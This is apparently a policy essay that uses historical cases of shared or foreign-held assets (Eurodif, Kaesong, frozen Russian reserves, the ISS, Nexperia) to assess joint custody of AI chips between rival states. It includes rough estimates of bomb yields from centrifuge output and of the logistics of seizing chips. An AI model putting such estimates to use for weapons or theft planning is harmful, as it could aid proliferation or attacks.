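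Iran withdrew first, though people often describe the dispute as a Western government cheating revolutionary Iran. In June 1979 its new government announced that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would stop buying enriched uranium, according to the court report *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. Iran then wanted its loan back, and French companies wanted compensation for lost Iranian contracts, including orders for nuclear power stations.

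The repayments on Iran's loan were in France, where the companies could ask a court to freeze them. Iran argued that a foreign state's money was immune. A Paris appeal court agreed in 1982 (*Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*, 2021), but France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 1984 (*Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, 2021). It held that creditors may seize a state's assets if the state had committed them to the commercial venture in dispute. As a result, money that Iran had provided to build a shared plant became security for claims against Iran.

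France repaid $330 million of the loan under an agreement made in late 1986, and Iran's parliament approved arbitration of the rest in May 1987, according to MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987). Groups close to Iran were holding French citizens hostage in Lebanon at the time, and many people in France suspected that the repayment was part of a deal for their release.

In July 1991 Iran's foreign minister came to Paris to settle the dispute and, according to French newspapers, asked at the last moment for enriched uranium. He went home without an agreement (*Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, Los Angeles Times). That autumn, arbitrators in Lausanne ordered Iran to pay three French companies $716 million for a cancelled power station (*Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute*, MEES, 1991).

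The parties settled at the end of the year. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for its loan, including interest, according to the Arms Control Association. American prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so this bought only about 60% of what the original $1 billion would have bought then. French companies also received compensation, partly through an export insurance company. Iran kept its indirect share of Eurodif but got no uranium, because France maintained that the contract had expired in 1990.

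Iran's share entitled it to a tenth of Eurodif's output, but France controlled the plant and could withhold delivery without confiscating anything. The stake did not restrain Iran either. The shah had valued the output, the revolutionaries did not, and by 1991 their government wanted it again. A hostage chosen to bind one government may have no value to its successor, which matters for any AI agreement meant to last for decades.

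Goldstein and Salib's equal split of inference compute would leave China in Iran's position if most of the machines were in the United States. A delay would also do far more damage than in the Eurodif dispute, which lasted about 12 years without making the uranium any less useful. At the 30% yearly loss of value assumed earlier, chips would be worth just over 1% of their original price after 12 years.

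Partnerships can also spread sensitive technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up Urenco to enrich uranium with advanced centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole centrifuge designs from Urenco and later passed them to Iran and Libya, among others, as the Washington Institute recounts. Eurodif's partners got less access and spread fewer secrets. Urenco later built a plant in the United States where Americans have no access to the technology inside. This "black box" model may be the most useful precedent for chips that must work on a rival's soil.

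### A multinational plant inside Iran

The black box was central to a plan by John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at MIT, in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006). They started from an idea that an expert group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had examined. Iran was already building an enrichment plant at Natanz and refused to stop, so they suggested bringing foreigners into the plant.

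Under the plan in Arms Control Wonk's *best option in bad situation*, several governments would form a partnership and lease all of Iran's enrichment equipment, and Iran would promise not to enrich uranium on its own. The partners would start bringing in leased Urenco machines within months and would have about 50,000 in place after seven years or more. Iran's own cruder machines would run only until the first Urenco batch started.

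Critics asked what would stop Iran from nationalising the plant, or from using it as cover for a secret one. Thomson, in *Open letter to the UK Government*, replied that both would be harder with foreign staff moving around the site, and that the sealed Urenco machines would be harder to copy. Foreign staff would be more useful against a secret plant than against nationalisation, because engineers can notice missing uranium but can't stop soldiers from seizing the plant. Sealing the machines protects their design, but it would not stop Iran from running them after a seizure.

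As a rough calculation, suppose each Urenco centrifuge did 40 units of separative work a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and a bomb took about 5,000 units starting from natural uranium. A first batch of 1,000 machines could then produce enough enriched uranium for about eight bombs a year, and all 50,000 could produce enough for about 400. Slow installation limits what a seizure would gain at the start, as Schelling's small steps do, but the finished plant would be a far greater prize than Iran's own machines. A shared data centre that grew over seven years would have the same problem, so a lock that stops captured machines from running matters more than one that hides how they work.

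Other proposals made the shared plant regional. An Arms Control Association article suggested that Iran deploy its advanced centrifuges in such a multinational plant instead of a national one. Princeton SPIA's *After the Deal* (2015) argued for a regional plant because limits in the nuclear deal that Iran and six powers were about to conclude would start to expire after ten years. Governments adopted neither idea, and the 2015 deal left enrichment under Iranian control, with limits and inspections.

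The idea of a consortium returned in the spring of 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed regional partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Washington wanted an arrangement that would end enrichment in Iran, while Tehran would accept partners only if it kept enriching on its own soil. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, before the negotiators had resolved this, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later.

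By December 2026, the reported terms no longer included the consortium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February, and a ceasefire followed in April. Gulf News' *US says Iran agrees to dilute uranium under peace deal* (2026) reports that in June the United States and Iran agreed to discuss how to handle Iran's enriched uranium. That agreement soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. Harisi's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026) reports that in September Iran offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party.

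Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, repeats a claim by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, based on unnamed sources, that Washington might let Iran enrich uranium on its own territory to 3.67%, a level suited to power stations. Even in this version, no foreign partners would run the plant. On 1 December, Qatar was still trying to revive the talks after a deadlock of several months (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). In late November, Iran's foreign minister was promoting a plan to reopen the strait in exchange for an end to the American blockade and sanctions (Yeni Şafak, *Araghchi*).

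Meanwhile Saudi Arabia, one of the proposed partners, signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in July 2026 that could, after a joint study, give it an enrichment plant of its own on Saudi soil. The agreement does not require the IAEA's strictest inspections, according to people familiar with it cited in Africanews' *US and Saudi Arabia sign new nuclear agreement* (2026). A plant that Washington helps an ally build may be easier to negotiate than one that Washington's enemies would have to share.

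Iran's offer to send uranium to a third party would be worth something because inspectors can weigh uranium. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and so no longer had that material. If the deal had ended badly, Russia could have sent it back. But inspectors need access to weigh the uranium. The last recorded stock of Iranian uranium enriched to 60% was about 440 kg, but by June 2026 inspectors had been allowed to visit only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power station (Massoud 2026, *Gulf and European states raise concern over Iran's nuclear programme*).

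Chips can be handed over the way uranium can, because a government that ships 10,000 of them abroad has 10,000 fewer at home. But a model can be copied, so a government could send its only declared copy to a neutral vault and keep ten others without leaving a gap in an inspector's records.

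## When crises came, did jointly held or foreign-held assets restrain states?

The coup attempt at Incirlik lasted one night, and the quarrel over Eurodif was mostly about money. Other governments have had much more serious disputes while each side still held something the other wanted. The two Koreas shared an industrial park until 2016. Russia had about $300 billion of reserves that Western governments could freeze when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and a Chinese company owned a Dutch chipmaker when the Dutch government intervened to control it in 2025. Russia and the United States still run a space station together.

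### South Korean factories in North Korea

The Kaesong Industrial Complex opened in 2004, just north of the border between the Koreas. South Korean firms supplied the machines and managers, and North Korea supplied the workers and collected their wages in dollars. In 2015 the complex had 124 South Korean manufacturers, with about 54,000 North Korean workers and 800 South Koreans, according to *The Shutdown of the Joint North/South Korean Kaesong Industrial Complex* (Manyin, 2016), a US Congressional Research Service report.

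Both governments had money at stake in the Gaesong Industrial Complex. South Korea and its companies had invested 1.019 trillion won, roughly $930 million, according to a ministry statement in International Trade Compliance Update's *South Korea Shuts Down Gaesong Industrial Complex* (2016). North Korea earned about $120 million from the complex in 2015, and Manyin estimates it may have produced 20–30% of the country's exports.

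Some South Koreans argued that the Kaesong industrial complex restrained North Korea, but it does not seem to have done so in 2010. In March a South Korean warship sank, killing 46 sailors, and an international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo. In November North Korean artillery shelled Yeonpyeong Island and killed four people. After the sinking Seoul cut its other economic ties with the North but left Kaesong open, and the complex kept growing. Both governments shielded the complex from their disputes, which kept it running but also showed Pyongyang that it could kill fifty South Koreans without losing the income.

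North Korea began the first shutdown of Kaesong on 3 April 2013, when it stopped South Koreans and their goods from entering, and it withdrew its own workers on 9 April, as Snyder recounts in *Kaesong Closure and the U.S.-South Korea Summit*. Its stated reason was the annual American and South Korean military exercises. The factories stood idle for about five months before reopening, and both sides lost money. North Korea's return after walking out is the best evidence that Kaesong had some influence on it. In the reopening agreement, the two governments promised to keep the complex running whatever happened between them.

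South Korea broke that promise in February 2016, after the North's fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch. President Park Geun-hye's government said Pyongyang had spent Kaesong's revenue on weapons, though a panel that the next government appointed found little evidence for this. The North expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze everything in the complex and put the zone under military control.

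By closing the joint industrial park, Seoul in effect gave up assets that had cost $930 million, nearly eight times the $120 million a year it denied the North. The North carried out two more nuclear tests by September 2017, and Seoul had no comparable income left to withhold. Ten years after the closure, South Korea's Unification Ministry called it "self-inflicted", according to *Seoul laments ‘self-inflicted’ closure of joint industrial park with North Korea* (Kim, 2026).

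South Korea had also supplied the complex's electricity, and it cut the power the day after it announced the closure. The cutoff did roughly what a lock on a chip is meant to do, but only briefly. In 2017, reports appeared that the North was using some of the clothing factories. Satellite pictures from September 2026 show buses at several of the South Korean factories, according to VOA's *North Korea shows signs of using former joint industrial complex*. Fewer than 100 of the nearly 300 buses once parked at the depot remain, and a new building stands on a plot that a South Korean food company used.

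North and South Korea opened a liaison office at Kaesong in September 2018, during a thaw. On 16 June 2020 the North blew it up in protest at leaflets that defectors were sending across the border. South Korea sued in its own courts three years later, and in September 2026 a judge ordered North Korea to pay 44.6 billion won, about $32.5 million, as Lee (2026) reports in *Seoul court orders N. Korea to pay W44.6b*. South Korea has no practical way to collect.

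### Russia's reserves

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its central bank had roughly $640 billion in reserves. Within days Western governments froze almost half of them, a sum equal to about a sixth of Russia's annual economic output. If a large enough hostage could prevent a war by its size alone, this one probably would have.

But Moscow seems not to have expected the freeze. Western governments had left Russia's reserves alone when it annexed Crimea in 2014, and they did not clearly threaten to freeze them before the 2022 invasion. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March 2022 that nobody forecasting Western sanctions would have thought of it. If the Kremlin gave a freeze a one in ten chance, its expected loss on the $300 billion would have been $30 billion, less than 2% of a year's output. The case is therefore a poor test of whether a state shows restraint when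 it knows its assets are hostage.

Russia gave an ambiguous warning sign before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Between 2017 and 2021 it cut the dollar's share of its reserves from nearly a half to about a sixth and bought more euros, yuan and gold, apparently because it feared the United States more than the European Union. A government planning to break a promise has a reason to first move its assets out of the other side's reach, so a state sharing a data centre with a rival would have reason to worry if the rival began removing its chips.

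### Who may keep the money, and on what terms

Most of the frozen money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. It had €204 billion of immobilised Russian assets by October 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026). As bonds owned by Russia's central bank matured, they turned into cash that Euroclear could not pay out. The company invests the cash and passes most of the earnings, €8 billion so far, to the European Union for Ukraine.

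Until December 2025, the EU's freeze on Russian central bank assets lapsed every six months unless all 27 governments agreed to renew it, so any one of them could end it. If each had an independent 1% chance of refusing, the freeze would have had about a 24% chance of ending at every renewal. The EU then moved the freeze to an emergency clause of its treaties, under which governments decide by qualified majority (Mayer Brown, 2025). *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that this is foreign policy in disguise and exceeds the EU's powers. A joint custody treaty would need to settle in advance whether a single holder can release the assets or a majority must agree, because the first rule favours the state that handed them over and the second favours the holders.

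The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) lets Russia recover its money only if it ends the war, pays Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction and no longer seriously threatens the European economy. The World Bank and its partners put the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion in February 2025, and the EU holds about €210 billion (roughly $235 billion) of Russian assets. Even if Russia had to pay only half the bill, it would spend more than it got back. On 2 December 2026 its foreign ministry said it would pay no reparations at all, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Russie rejette les réparations pour l'Ukraine* (2026). Held assets give their owner no reason to behave better if recovering them costs more than they are worth, whatever effect they may have had before the breach.

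The holders of Russia's frozen assets have meanwhile proposed uses for them. The economists Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Kosenko want the EU to confiscate the assets, according to European Pravda's December 2026 summary of their column. In October, the United States proposed that Europe unfreeze part of the money and transfer it to a structure controlled by Washington, but Europe refused, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Meduza (2026). In November, the European Commission proposed using income from the assets to repay another €70 billion of lending to Ukraine. Report.az's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026), which relays Russian media, says this means keeping them frozen for at least 35 years. That figure appears to come from dividing total repayments of €140 billion by €4 billion of income a year, so it is better read as an estimate than as a decision.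 Still, Moscow has less and less reason to think that good behaviour would bring its money back.

Governments have not confiscated the Russian central bank's assets, partly because of Euroclear. Its chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said in November that the company owes the bank about €185 billion. Euroclear would go bankrupt if governments moved the cash elsewhere but left it with the debt, she said, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. She has also said that international investors have begun to doubt the EU's respect for the law.

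Russia's central bank also sued Euroclear for €200.1 billion, €181.5 billion of it for direct losses and the rest for lost income, according to Interfax (2026). A Moscow court awarded the full sum in May 2026, and an appeal failed in July. EU law forbids European courts to enforce the judgment, but the dispute still cost Euroclear €233 million in direct expenses in the first nine months of the year. A country that agreed to hold American and Chinese chips should expect similar treatment from either state if that state felt cheated.

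### Aircraft and satellites that Russia kept

Russia also had foreign assets it could hold hostage in 2022. Its airlines were flying more than 400 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies, worth perhaps $10 billion. EU sanctions required the companies to end the leases by 28 March. Owners recovered some of the planes, but Russia restricted aircraft exports on 10 March. Four days later, a new law let airlines register the foreign planes in Russia and keep flying them.

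The planes did not stop Western governments from imposing sanctions. They were worth about a thirtieth of the reserves those governments had just frozen, and they belonged to private firms, mostly Irish, whose losses governments did not have to cover. In June 2025, after the firms had spent three years in disputes with insurers, the High Court in London found that the Russian export order had caused the loss and that war-risk insurers had to pay. The claims were worth around $4.5 billion, and AerCap, the largest lessor, won about $1 billion.

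Most of Russia's airline fleet was still flying in 2025, although Boeing and Airbus had stopped supplying spare parts and many people had expected shortages within a year or two. The airlines took parts from grounded planes and bought others through third countries. This weakens the case that a seized data centre would soon fail without its maker's support. Chips do need firmware updates and replacements, but anyone who seized them for one large training run would need to keep them working only for months.

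Russia paid for some of the foreign-leased planes it kept after invading Ukraine in 2022. In 2023 a Russian insurer paid AerCap, a leasing company, $645 million for 17 aircraft and five engines. The settlement cleared the title, so the airlines could fly the planes abroad without fear that a court would impound them. A state that seized chips would not have this reason to pay, because it could use them without taking them abroad.

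The British satellite company OneWeb had 36 satellites at Baikonur, ready to launch on a Russian rocket on 4 March 2022. Russia's space agency demanded a guarantee that nobody would use them for military purposes and told the British government to sell its stake in the company. Britain refused, and the satellites stayed at Baikonur. OneWeb wrote off $229 million for the lost satellites and launches. Within three weeks it had found a new launch provider, SpaceX, and a year later it had enough satellites in orbit for global coverage.

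Baikonur is Kazakh territory leased to Russia. Kazakhstan had no quarrel with Britain, but Russian staff ran the site and controlled whether the satellites could leave. Putting a shared data centre in a neutral country gives little protection if one of the rivals provides the guards.

The satellites were almost exactly the kind of hostage Williamson recommended, because they were valuable to OneWeb and useless to Russia. They still gave Russia no influence over the British government, because OneWeb could replace them and the government cared more about refusing the demand than about $229 million. Russia also lost a good customer for its rockets.

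### A space station that neither side can fly alone

Astronauts have lived on the International Space Station since 2000. Its Russian modules and visiting cargo ships raise its orbit as it slowly sinks. Its American part has gyroscopes that keep the station pointing the right way, and solar panels that supply much of the electricity the Russian modules use. The gyroscopes can absorb only a limited amount of twisting, so Russian thrusters occasionally have to relieve them. If the two parts separated, the American part would have trouble staying in orbit and the Russian part would be short of power.

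On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, asked on social media who would stop the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. In March he shared a video in which cosmonauts left the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei behind and undocked the Russian modules. On 30 March Vande Hei came home in a Russian capsule with two cosmonauts, as planned. In July the two agencies agreed to exchange seats, so that each would regularly carry one of the other's crew members, and Putin replaced Rogozin the same day. Rogozin's successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024, but in April 2023 Russia committed to staying until 2028. A NASA astronaut flew to the station on a Russian rocket as recently as November 2025.

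The International Space Station partnership lasted when so much other cooperation broke down, partly because of the station's engineering. Neither side could gain by seizing the other's modules, and withdrawing would have wrecked its own. Russia also had nowhere else to send cosmonauts, whereas OneWeb could buy other rockets. Both agencies always had people aboard, so a sudden break would have been obviously dangerous.

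The International Space Station partnership also survived because the station mattered very little to the war in Ukraine. American sanctions hit Russia's aerospace industry but left room for civil space cooperation, and Moscow would have gained nothing on the battlefield by leaving. We don't know whether the partnership would survive if one half of the station became a decisive weapon. Mutual dependence secured both governments' good conduct aboard the station, but it plainly did not restrain the invasion.

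This record is less discouraging for joint custody of AI than it sounds. An arrangement over chips would mainly have to secure promises about training runs, which depend directly on the chips, and nobody should expect it to prevent a war over Taiwan. But data centres are much easier to divide than space stations. A thousand working chips removed from a data centre still make a smaller computer, while a module undocked from the station lacks enough power. Designers would have to use shared keys to create the mutual dependence that the station has.

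NASA has also been reducing its dependence on Russia. American cargo ships raised the station's orbit in 2022 and 2024. NASA's earlier plans relied on Russian ships to bring the station down at the end of its life, but in 2024 it hired SpaceX to build a vehicle to do this for up to $843 million. Each rival is likely to reduce its dependence on the other once the other has threatened to exploit it.

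### Nexperia, and a production line cut in two

Nexperia makes diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each and go into cars and equipment such as server power supplies. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought control of it for about $3.6 billion in a deal struck in 2018. Most of the silicon comes from a factory in Hamburg, but roughly 70% of the finished chips pass through a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China.

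In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, on its export blacklist. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, because he feared that its Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within a week, at the request of other Nexperia executives, a court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

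Beijing answered on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese operation to export its products. Within weeks, carmakers were running out of parts they had hardly thought about, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year and Beijing began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

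Retaliation succeeded more clearly here than in any of the other cases. Beijing responded within days because it had little to lose by stopping exports and could reverse the decision at any time. The Dutch had a good deal to lose, as did the German car industry, which had no say in the matter.

The success was partial. The Amsterdam court was independent of the minister, and in February 2026 it ordered an investigation into the company and kept the chief executive suspended. French courts had complicated the Eurodif dispute in a similar way. If a shared AI site had private owners, a judge could take control of it away from one rival even if no government had decided to break the agreement, and that rival might not believe the court had acted independently.

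Nexperia's European and Chinese operations also began to separate. In late October 2025, the European side stopped sending silicon to the Dongguan plant, saying the plant had not paid, and the Chinese side looked for domestic suppliers. Each side had learned that the other could halt its production, and each started building the capacity it lacked. A lasting break can therefore remain even after exports resume.

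### How the cases compare

| Asset | Value to the giver | Value to the holder | Could one side run it alone? | What was at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaesong | About $930m invested by South Korea | Factories, and wages while they ran | North Korea, partly, once it had power | Nuclear weapons, South Korean security | Closed by the South, taken by the North |
| Russian reserves | About $300bn | Income, and security for loans | Yes | Control of Ukraine | Still frozen, income goes to Ukraine |
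| Leased aircraft | Perhaps $10bn | A working airline fleet | Yes, with improvised parts | Western sanctions | Mostly kept, some paid for |
| OneWeb satellites | Part of a $229m write-off | Almost nothing | No | Britain's stake in OneWeb | Kept, then replaced |
| Space station | Each side's only working station | Little without the other half | No | Little beyond the station | Still shared |
| Nexperia | About $3.6bn | Control of chip supply | Neither half at first | Technology, car production | Exports resumed, company split |

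Whoever held the assets kept nearly everything they could run by themselves and began using most of it within a few years. Where neither side could manage alone, cooperation continued or partly came back. But the stakes were also lower on the space station and at Nexperia than in Ukraine or over North Korea's bomb, and six cases are too few to tell how much of the result to credit to engineering and how much to lower stakes. A shared data centre built like the space station, but worth a decisive lead to whoever controlled it, would combine mutual dependence with high stakes, which none of these cases did.

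Chips would probably be most like the aircraft. Both are very valuable to the holder, run without the owner's help and wear out slowly enough to be worth stealing. Unlike frozen reserves, which earn interest during a dispute, seized chips would lose value every year.

None of these assets was a hostage in the strict sense, handed over to secure a specific promise with an agreed penalty for breaking it. Kaesong came closest after the 2013 agreement, but that agreement named no penalty. Western governments decided to freeze Russia's reserves only after the invasion. These cases are therefore better evidence about valuable assets that happened to be within a rival's reach than about a treaty that specified in advance what both governments would lose.

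The sample also leans towards failures, because successful deterrence leaves little trace. Suppose 100 governments are tempted to break a promise and fear of losing an asset abroad stops 80 of them. A study of the resulting crises would find 20 failures and no successes, because the 80 quiet cases look the same as years in which nobody was tempted. Some of the quiet years at Kaesong may have been successes, and perhaps China has held back from some step against Taiwan because of its large holdings of American government debt. Public sources can't show either, because the evidence would be in the minutes of meetings where officials talked a leader out of something, which neither Pyongyang nor Beijing publishes.

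## Would a shared data centre be seized or attacked in a crisis?

The assets in those earlier crises were factories, money, aircraft and satellites. In 2026 a government at war attacked large commercial data centres for the first time, and the damage gives some idea of how a shared AI site might fare.

### What Iran hit in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two of them, both in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

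Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster of chips offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. The emergency response can also disrupt a data centre. At one of the UAE sites, crews reportedly switched off the mains supply and the generators to contain the blaze, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*.

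Amazon had prepared for accidents by dividing each of its regions into at least three zones, some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other, so that if one fails, the others can take over. Its sites have guards, fences and cameras, which are meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The first Iranian strikes knocked out two of the three UAE zones. About 60 services failed in the first days, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, and Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments.

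A second Bahrain zone went down in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September, Amazon announced that it could not restore anything customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in Hindustan Times, counted more than 130 services still disrupted in the UAE that month and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each.

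Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon's Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi. On 21 July the Guards claimed to have destroyed the Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power station (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). Altawell (2026) noted in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody had independently verified this. Amazon's public service reports could not confirm or refute the claim because the region had been offline for months.

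Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages, though insurance costs have risen sharply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). But two governments that had put most of their chips in one place could not absorb its loss the way a company with dozens of data centre regions can absorb the loss of one.

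The data centres Iran hit served ordinary cloud customers, and Iran owned no part of them. The strikes are good evidence of how easily an outsider can disable a data centre, but no evidence of how a partner or host would behave. There seems to be no public case of a partner or host seizing a large AI site.

### What a host, a partner and an outsider would get

The host state could seize a shared data centre most easily, since its police could occupy the building in an afternoon, but it may not need to. Brookings warns that governments can often use their own laws to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate, and that a host gains leverage over a country whose AI industry depends on data centres it can't easily move.

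Dependence on foreign chips might deter a host from seizing a shared data centre. The UAE's advanced chips are American, and so is much of the software that runs on them. Washington has let the country's two main AI companies buy such chips without a licence, but only until 6 April 2027 unless American officials decide otherwise, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). The Journal puts the cost of each gigawatt at $50 billion or more. At that price, seizing the first 200 megawatts of the planned five-gigawatt campus would gain the UAE about $10 billion of machines and probably lose it the other $240 billion. Seizure would be much more attractive once the campus was finished, because the host would then lose only replacement chips.

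A partner would want to take the chips and deny them to the other partner. If the site were in a third country, it would have to overpower the host's guards, then either hold the building or empty it. A server with eight H100 chips weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would fill about 80 lorries carrying 20 tonnes each. To run them at home, the partner would need a site with perhaps 140 megawatts of spare power and cooling. Brookings notes that chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while some others, such as Cerebras's very large WSE-3, are much harder to steal. Chips that are hard to move would hinder a raider but not the host, which could seize them and leave them in place.

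A partner with engineers in the building would do better to copy a model's weights quietly in peacetime than to send soldiers for them, because a raid would reveal the theft. The partner would also gain less than the host from detaining the other side's engineers, because the partner's own staff have worked beside them and already know much of what they know. In a crisis, the partner's remaining motive for an attack is mostly to deny the host the use of the machines. If the partner holds one of the keys, it can do that by withholding its approval, so it has less reason to bomb the data centre.

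An outsider such as Iran would gain nothing from attacking a shared data centre except denying its owners the compute and spreading fear. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, describes Iran's strategy as answering military strength with economic pain. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, told the Journal that data centres resemble ships in the Strait of Hormuz, because hitting two scares off the rest. Locks on the chips don't stop this kind of attacker, because it doesn't want to run them.

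An outsider can also put pressure on the host country. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, warned Gulf governments in October to give no money, land or energy to AI companies that Tehran accuses of helping its enemies. A small host that received such a threat might close a shared site even if no one attacked it, and both partners would lose it.

Chinese part-ownership might have protected the Gulf sites, since Iran sells most of its oil to China and would presumably have hesitated to bomb a building full of Chinese engineers. Iran also objected specifically to the data centres' military use, which Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames on Washington. Iran's Mehr news agency argued in November that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims loses the immunity of a civilian building. If a shared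 site did no military work, and Chinese engineers could confirm this, Iran would have a weaker excuse to attack it. But it would still have a motive, and other outsiders depend less on China.

### The incentive to move first

A government may seize a shared site, even if it does not much want to, because it fears the other side will seize it first. Suppose that, for each of two partners, continuing to run the site in peace is worth 100. Seizing it first is worth 40, because the captor gets the machines but loses the partnership. Having the other partner seize it first is worth −60.

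Let p be the chance, in one government's estimate, that the other is about to move. If it waits, it can expect

100 × (1 − p) − 60 × p = 100 − 160p.

Seizing is worth 40 whatever the other side intended, so it is better than not seizing when 40 is more than 100 − 160p, which means when p is more than 60/160, or 37.5%. If the seized equipment were useless to the captor, seizing would be worth 0, and the threshold would rise to 100/160, or 62.5%.

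In general, the threshold is the difference in value between peace and seizing first, divided by the difference in value between peace and being seized from. The table shows the threshold for other invented values.

| Situation | Peace | Seizing first | Being seized from | Seizing pays if the chance of the rival's move exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 40 | −60 | 37.5% |
| Seized equipment is useless | 100 | 0 | −60 | 62.5% |
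| Vetoes have stalled the joint work | 60 | 40 | −60 | 17% |
| Stalled work, useless equipment | 60 | 0 | −60 | 50% |
| The site gives its captor a lasting lead | 100 | 90 | −60 | 6% |

A quarrel between the partners makes a seizure seem more likely and the partnership less valuable. The partnership in the starting example can survive a fair amount of suspicion, but one whose members have spent a year blocking each other's training runs can survive much less. If seizing the site brought a lasting lead, a government would do better to seize it even if it thought the chance of losing it was only one in ten.

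Fear could lead either government to seize or attack a shared data centre, even if neither wants the site. Washington might think a Chinese seizure unlikely, but then consider that Beijing is probably worried about an American one, and that this worry makes Beijing more likely to act first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar who would rather just leave. Each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

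An ambiguous event can raise a government's estimate of the risk of a seizure enough to justify seizing the site first. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington is planning a seizure, and then American engineers suddenly leave the site. Suppose also that Washington would withdraw them 90% of the time if it were planning a seizure and 10% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because of a threat from somebody else. In 100 such situations, 9 of the 10 with a plot would produce a withdrawal, and so would 9 of the 90 without one, so Beijing should now put the chance of a plot at 50%. That justifies seizing the site at once in the starting example, but not if the chips would be useless to whoever seized them.

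The calculation gives a government only two choices, whereas a real government could call its rival, ask for an inspection or suspend the machines. It also assumes that a seizure always succeeds. Governments seldom start wars because they fear an imminent attack. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars since 1816 that began mainly for that reason. This record is somewhat reassuring, but taking over a building on one's own soil is a much smaller step than starting a war, and the Dutch government took control of Nexperia without using force.

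### Chips that stop, and what is left to bargain with

A lock that needs both governments' keys is the most direct remedy, because it lowers the value of what a captor takes. An imperfect lock still helps. If the captor's engineers have an even chance of breaking it, seizing is worth 20 in the starting example and the threshold rises to 50%. But the lock only deters a government that believes beforehand that it will be hard to break. A government that wrongly thinks it can break the chips open in a week will treat them as worth taking.

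The permission also has to run out quickly, which means that an outsider who can cut a cable can halt both partners' work.

Disabling the machines has another drawback, because a seized asset is often useful as something to give back. Nexperia's parts began to move again partly because Beijing had only stopped exports and could let them resume. If the enclosures burn out the chips when soldiers break in, the captor can't offer to return working chips in exchange for a concession, and the victim has no reason to make one.

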